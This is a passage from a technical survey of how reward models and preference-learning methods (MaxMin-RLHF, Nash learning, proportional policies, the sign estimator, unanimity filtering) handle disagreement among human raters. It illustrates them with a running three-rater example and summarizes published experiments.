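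In the car example, ranking by the lowest utility puts B first, because B's lowest is 6 and A's is 0. This kind of ranking respects unanimous preferences if the distributions are accurate, because when every rater prefers X to Y, the bottom 1% of X's distribution can't lie below Y's. But it can violate them if the distribution is a fitted normal curve. Suppose half the raters value X at 10, the other half value it at 2, and everyone values Y at 1. A normal curve fitted to X has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, so its bottom 1% lies below −3 and Y ranks higher.

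*ResponseRank* (2025) instead uses agreement among repeated labels to estimate how strong a preference is. It trains the reward model to rank comparisons by strength as well as predict their direction. Training this way on MultiPref raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry loss. Using the raters' own statements about strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The model still gives each response a single score, so it ranks contested pairs too, ideally with a smaller gap between the scores.

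### A reward model for each rater

Separate distributions for each response don't show which raters disagree. Ben gives A its lowest utility and D its highest, but the distributions for A and D don't show that both utilities come from the same person. A personalized reward model keeps track of which rater gave which utility, but training a full model for every rater would take far too many labels.

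Low-rank methods reduce the cost by assuming that raters differ in how they weight a few shared reward functions. Rater $n$'s reward is

$$r_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,v_k(y),$$

where the $v_k$ are the shared functions and the $w_{nk}$ are the rater's weights. The developer learns both from comparisons that identify the rater. A new rater then needs only $K$ new weights. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them.

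One of these methods, LoRe, requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. So if one response scores at least as high as another on every shared function, it is at least as good for every rater the model can represent. Developers can therefore find some unanimous preferences without checking every rater. This shortcut doesn't work when weights can be negative, which Freedman allows so that one rater can dislike what another likes.

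Freedman uses the personalized models as a jury. A language model proposes several varied responses, each juror model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the developer collects a few labels from new raters, fits their weights, and adds their models to the jury without relearning the shared functions.

To test the idea, Freedman simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each had weights on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, with 200 random juries for each condition. Freedman compared four voting rules:

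- Plurality chooses the response with the most first places.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places.
- Borda's rule and Copeland's rule work as described earlier.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, this happened for only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff most often selected one response, while Borda and Copeland most often selected another. The voting rule mattered most for the juries that disagreed most. The experiment is only a demonstration, because Freedman chose the raters' weights by hand and supplied the six shared functions instead of learning them.

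With Ann, Ben and Cal as jurors, A wins under every rule except Borda's, which chooses B. None of the four rules can elect a response that every juror ranks below the same other candidate. Freedman prefers instant runoff because, unlike Borda's rule, it isn't affected by near-duplicate responses. Developers can inspect the rule and change it without retraining, which they can't do when it is implicit in a loss function.

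### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF (2024) divides raters into groups, fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big],$$

usually with a drift penalty. The algorithm finds the groups by alternately assigning raters and refitting the models, so it needs several comparisons that it can link to the same rater.

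If each of our three raters is a group, this maximin rule always chooses B, because B gives everyone at least 6 and any chance of A would put Ben below that. The rule never chooses a policy if another is strictly better for every group. But it can be indifferent to an improvement for Ann and Cal that doesn't affect the worst-off rater, even though nobody would object to it.

Maximin needs a common zero point for utilities as well as a common unit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out that comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards. If we add 10 to all of Ben's utilities, A gives every rater 10, while B gives Ann only 6, so maximin switches to A. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way whatever constant we add to each group's rewards.

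A developer can set the zero point by measuring each rater's gain over the starting model. If that model gives the four responses equally often, the maximin policy gives A one time in eight and B otherwise, so Ann and Ben each gain 1.5 and Cal gains slightly more. This convention is easier to defend than arbitrary constants, but it makes the result depend on how often the starting model gives each response.

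Finding the groups is also difficult. Aouad and colleagues used the MaxMin-RLHF grouping algorithm to estimate the average utility of 200 simulated people. Using two groups gave better results than the standard loss, but results got worse with three or five. Aouad and colleagues suggest that smaller groups left too little data for each model, or that the algorithm settled on poor groupings. Their test measured average utility, so it doesn't show how well the method protects the worst-off group.

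### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback needs no common scale because it uses only win rates. It treats alignment as a game between two policies, each of which tries to produce the response that raters prefer:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the solution $\pi$. Without a drift penalty, this solution is the maximal lottery from social choice theory. It gives no probability to a response that everyone ranks below another.

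In the car example, A beats each rival two to one, so the maximal lottery always picks A, which is Ben's least favorite response. The size of the majority doesn't matter. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if two responses split raters almost evenly, both Nash learning and RLHF without a drift penalty put all the probability on the slightly more popular one. A tiny change in the win rate can therefore reverse the policy completely.

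The maximal lottery randomizes when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank X over Y over Z, 35% rank Y over Z over X, and 25% rank Z over X over Y. A formula in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives X a probability of 50%, Y 20% and Z 30%. Z is more likely than Y although fewer raters rank it first, so the probabilities don't represent shares of support.

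Pásztor and colleagues compared Nash learning with standard RLHF on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They estimated preferences from HelpSteer2, whose human ratings cover five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. According to the preference model, the Nash policy's responses beat the RLHF policy's 60.7% of the time and the starting model's 72.1% of the time. The RLHF policy's responses beat the starting model's 59.3% of the time.

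This is a sizable advantage, but the comparison favors Nash learning, which trains a policy to win this kind of contest. The researchers also tried 45 combinations of settings for Nash learning and only nine for RLHF. The score reflects an estimated population preference, so it doesn't show whether raters with minority views liked the responses.

Their own method trains a leader to write a response and a follower to improve on it. Under the preference model, the follower's responses beat the Nash policy's 59.4% of the time, but the method has to generate a second response. It can also help individual users when preferences are cyclic. If the three groups in the cycle are equally large, three draws from the maximal lottery include a given user's favorite about 70% of the time. The leader's response and two successive follower responses always include it, because each follower response moves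 one step around the cycle. This wouldn't help Ben, because no response beats A by majority, so the follower's best reply to A is A again.

### Giving each view its share

A policy could instead pick a rater at random and give that rater's favorite response, a rule economists call random dictatorship. Two of Ann, Ben and Cal rank A first and the other ranks B first, so the policy would give A two thirds of the time and B one third. This rule requires knowing how many raters rank each response first, which can't be computed from anonymous comparisons.

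Win rates do set an upper limit, however. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such raters can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_i$ and set

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

A's lowest win rate is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. C and D each lose unanimously to B, so their lowest win rates are 0. The formula gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3, as random dictatorship would. Ben's expected utility is 2, compared with 0 under the maximal lottery and 6 under maximin.

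The method excludes responses that lose unanimously to another, but it can still choose a policy when every rater would prefer a different one. In the earlier example with J, K and L, every pair splits evenly, so the method gives each response a third of the time, for an expected utility of 4.67 per rater. A coin toss between J and K would give each rater an expected utility of 5. If L were worth 6 to each rater instead of 4, the win rates and the policy would stay the same, but both raters would be better off with L every time.

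Proportional policies also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share $w$ of raters can't raise its favorite's probability above $(1+w)/2$. For a tenth of raters, that probability can't exceed 55%, and the limit is usually lower.

One experiment tested the proportional policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, with 100,000 sampled comparisons in each of 50 runs. The measure was the lowest ratio, across all movies, between a policy's probability of choosing a movie and the share of people who ranked it first. This averaged 0.49 for the proportional policy. It was zero for both RLHF and Nash learning, so each gave no probability to at least one movie that some people ranked first. The proportional policy's picks were less popular, winning 60% of comparisons with randomly chosen movies, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77%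 for Nash learning.

The language model results were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the color preferences of 1,000 simulated raters. The proportional method's lowest ratio reached only 0.09, and its model beat the starting version 62% of the time. DPO's lowest ratio was zero, but its model won 86% of the time. On a larger set of prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated raters with different tastes in style, the ratio was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO, with nearly equal win rates. For raters who wanted different levels of expertise, the ratios were 0.14 and 0.13. So a trained model may not give each group close to its share, even when the formula would.

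### Ranking by the average with fewer assumptions

The sign estimator, described earlier, scores a reward model only on how many labels it predicts correctly, so it too needs only anonymous comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues need their symmetry assumption to prove that following the majority on every pair ranks responses by average utility. Under that assumption, if two responses have the same average utility, raters' deviations from the average favor each equally often, so the win rate is 50%. Raising one response's average utility raises its win rate. A response therefore wins most comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher.

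If scores are unrestricted and all pairs are equally common, the method amounts to Kemeny's rule, which respects unanimous preferences between responses. In the car example it ranks A, B, C, D. It would still put A first if Ben's utility for B were 8 instead of 6, even though B would then have a higher average utility than A.

The symmetry assumption can fail badly. Aouad and colleagues criticize the standard loss with an example in which 70% of raters slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the majority's utility gap is 1, the first option wins just over 51% of comparisons, so the standard loss ranks it higher no matter how much the minority dislikes it. The sign estimator gives the same ranking. It corrects how the standard loss combines many pairs, but it can't recover the strength of a minority's preference from one win rate.

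Each of the 200 AI personas in their experiment was based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear utility function to each persona and treated the average function as the truth. The sign estimator lowered the rate of ranking errors, as described earlier, and also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. Unrelated weights would be about 90 degrees apart, so the estimate was still far from exact.

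The sign estimator's advantage grew as the personas' preferences were made more different. The method also tolerates some violation of its symmetry assumption, since the simulated population didn't satisfy it exactly. But the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it can take eight times as many labels.

The table compares the methods. The last column uses the raters' original utilities and ignores the drift penalty.

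| Method | What it needs from raters | Does it respect unanimity? | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional reward, ranked by its low end | Anonymous comparisons | Between responses, if the distributions are accurate | B first |
| Jury of personalized models | Comparisons linked to each rater | Between candidates, as the juror models rank them | A under three voting rules, B under Borda's |
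| Maximin | Linked comparisons, a common scale and a zero point | Excludes policies that are strictly worse for everyone | Always B |
| Maximal lottery | Anonymous comparisons | Between responses | Always A |
| Proportional policy | Anonymous comparisons | Between responses | A two thirds of the time, B one third |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous comparisons | Between responses, if scores are unrestricted and pairs equally common | A first |

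### Training only on agreed pairs

No published experiment appears to compare a language model trained on raters' unanimity order with one trained on a scalar reward from the same labels. The stochastic dominance method described earlier has similar aims, but its test used a simulated robot. Researchers have, however, trained language models using only the comparisons on which raters agree.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* does this to learn average utility. It collects a label from each type of rater for every pair and discards the pair if the labels differ. Suppose rater $i$'s choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward gap of $\delta_i$ between X and Y. Then

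$$\frac{P(\text{all choose X})}{P(\text{all choose Y})} = \prod_i \frac{\sigma(\delta_i)}{\sigma(-\delta_i)} = e^{\sum_i \delta_i}.$$

The agreed labels thus reveal the sum of the raters' gaps. If the utilities in the car example were also Bradley-Terry rewards, A's total lead over B would be 1, so 73% of the labels on which all three raters agreed would favor A. But they would agree in only about one in 316 rounds, because agreement would require at least one of them to choose against their own preference.

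Training on agreed labels therefore does not keep the unanimity order. It ranks A above B because of occasional accidental agreements, while the order leaves them unranked. Discarding so much data is hard to avoid. The paper proves that with more than three types of rater, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy for average utility must ignore every pair with conflicting labels.

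The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts with labels from three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on ordinary anonymous labels matched the true average ranking on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on labels that all three types agreed on matched it on 93.9%. For policies trained directly on the labels, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. However, the researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so they lost no pairs, and the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform if disagreement reduced the number of pairs.

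Developers also drop contested pairs to remove noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline with three raters per pair that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so if every rater picks one of the two responses, only unanimous pairs survive. *OSReward* (2026) applies a similar filter to AI judges of computer-use tasks, keeping examples with near-unanimous verdicts for training and dropping ambiguous ones. Neither source compares its filter with training on the unfiltered data.

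In the car example, the three-rater filter keeps exactly the comparisons in the unanimity order. But the pipeline then fits a scalar reward to these pairs, so the reward model still gives A a score. Because no label on this prompt involves A, that score depends entirely on what the model learned from other prompts. Filtering therefore removes the disagreement from the data, but the model still ranks A. No leading AI laboratory appears to have described a production reward model that leaves contested pairs unranked. The clearest example of treating them differently is the kind of filtering in HelpSteer2.

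Work on optimizing several objectives comes closer to training on a partial order. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varied the share of pairs on which two objectives conflicted and found that conflicts worsened DPO's trade-offs between them. *GPDPO* (2026) trains on pairs in which one response dominates another across several reward functions. It builds on methods that sample a group of responses, compare each with the others and discard those on which the rewards conflict.

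Suppose the three raters' utilities were the rewards and each response were compared with the group average. C and D are both below average for Ann and Cal but above average for Ben, so a filter would discard them, although all three raters prefer C to D. *GPDPO* recovers such pairs without generating or scoring more responses, and its experiments showed consistent improvements across the rewards. This is the best available evidence that dominance pairs contain a useful training signal. But reward functions score every response consistently, so the experiments don't show whether the signal would still be useful with human raters, whose labels contain mistakes and gaps.

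A direct test with human raters would be hard to interpret on current benchmarks. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for images and text, collects three judgments for each comparison of two responses. It excludes comparisons on which all three raters differ or most call the responses equal, and uses the majority's choice for the rest. When raters split two to one in favor of a response, that response therefore counts as the correct answer. A model that left A and B unranked would lose accuracy on such a test, even if it represented Ann, Ben and Cal's preferences perfectly.
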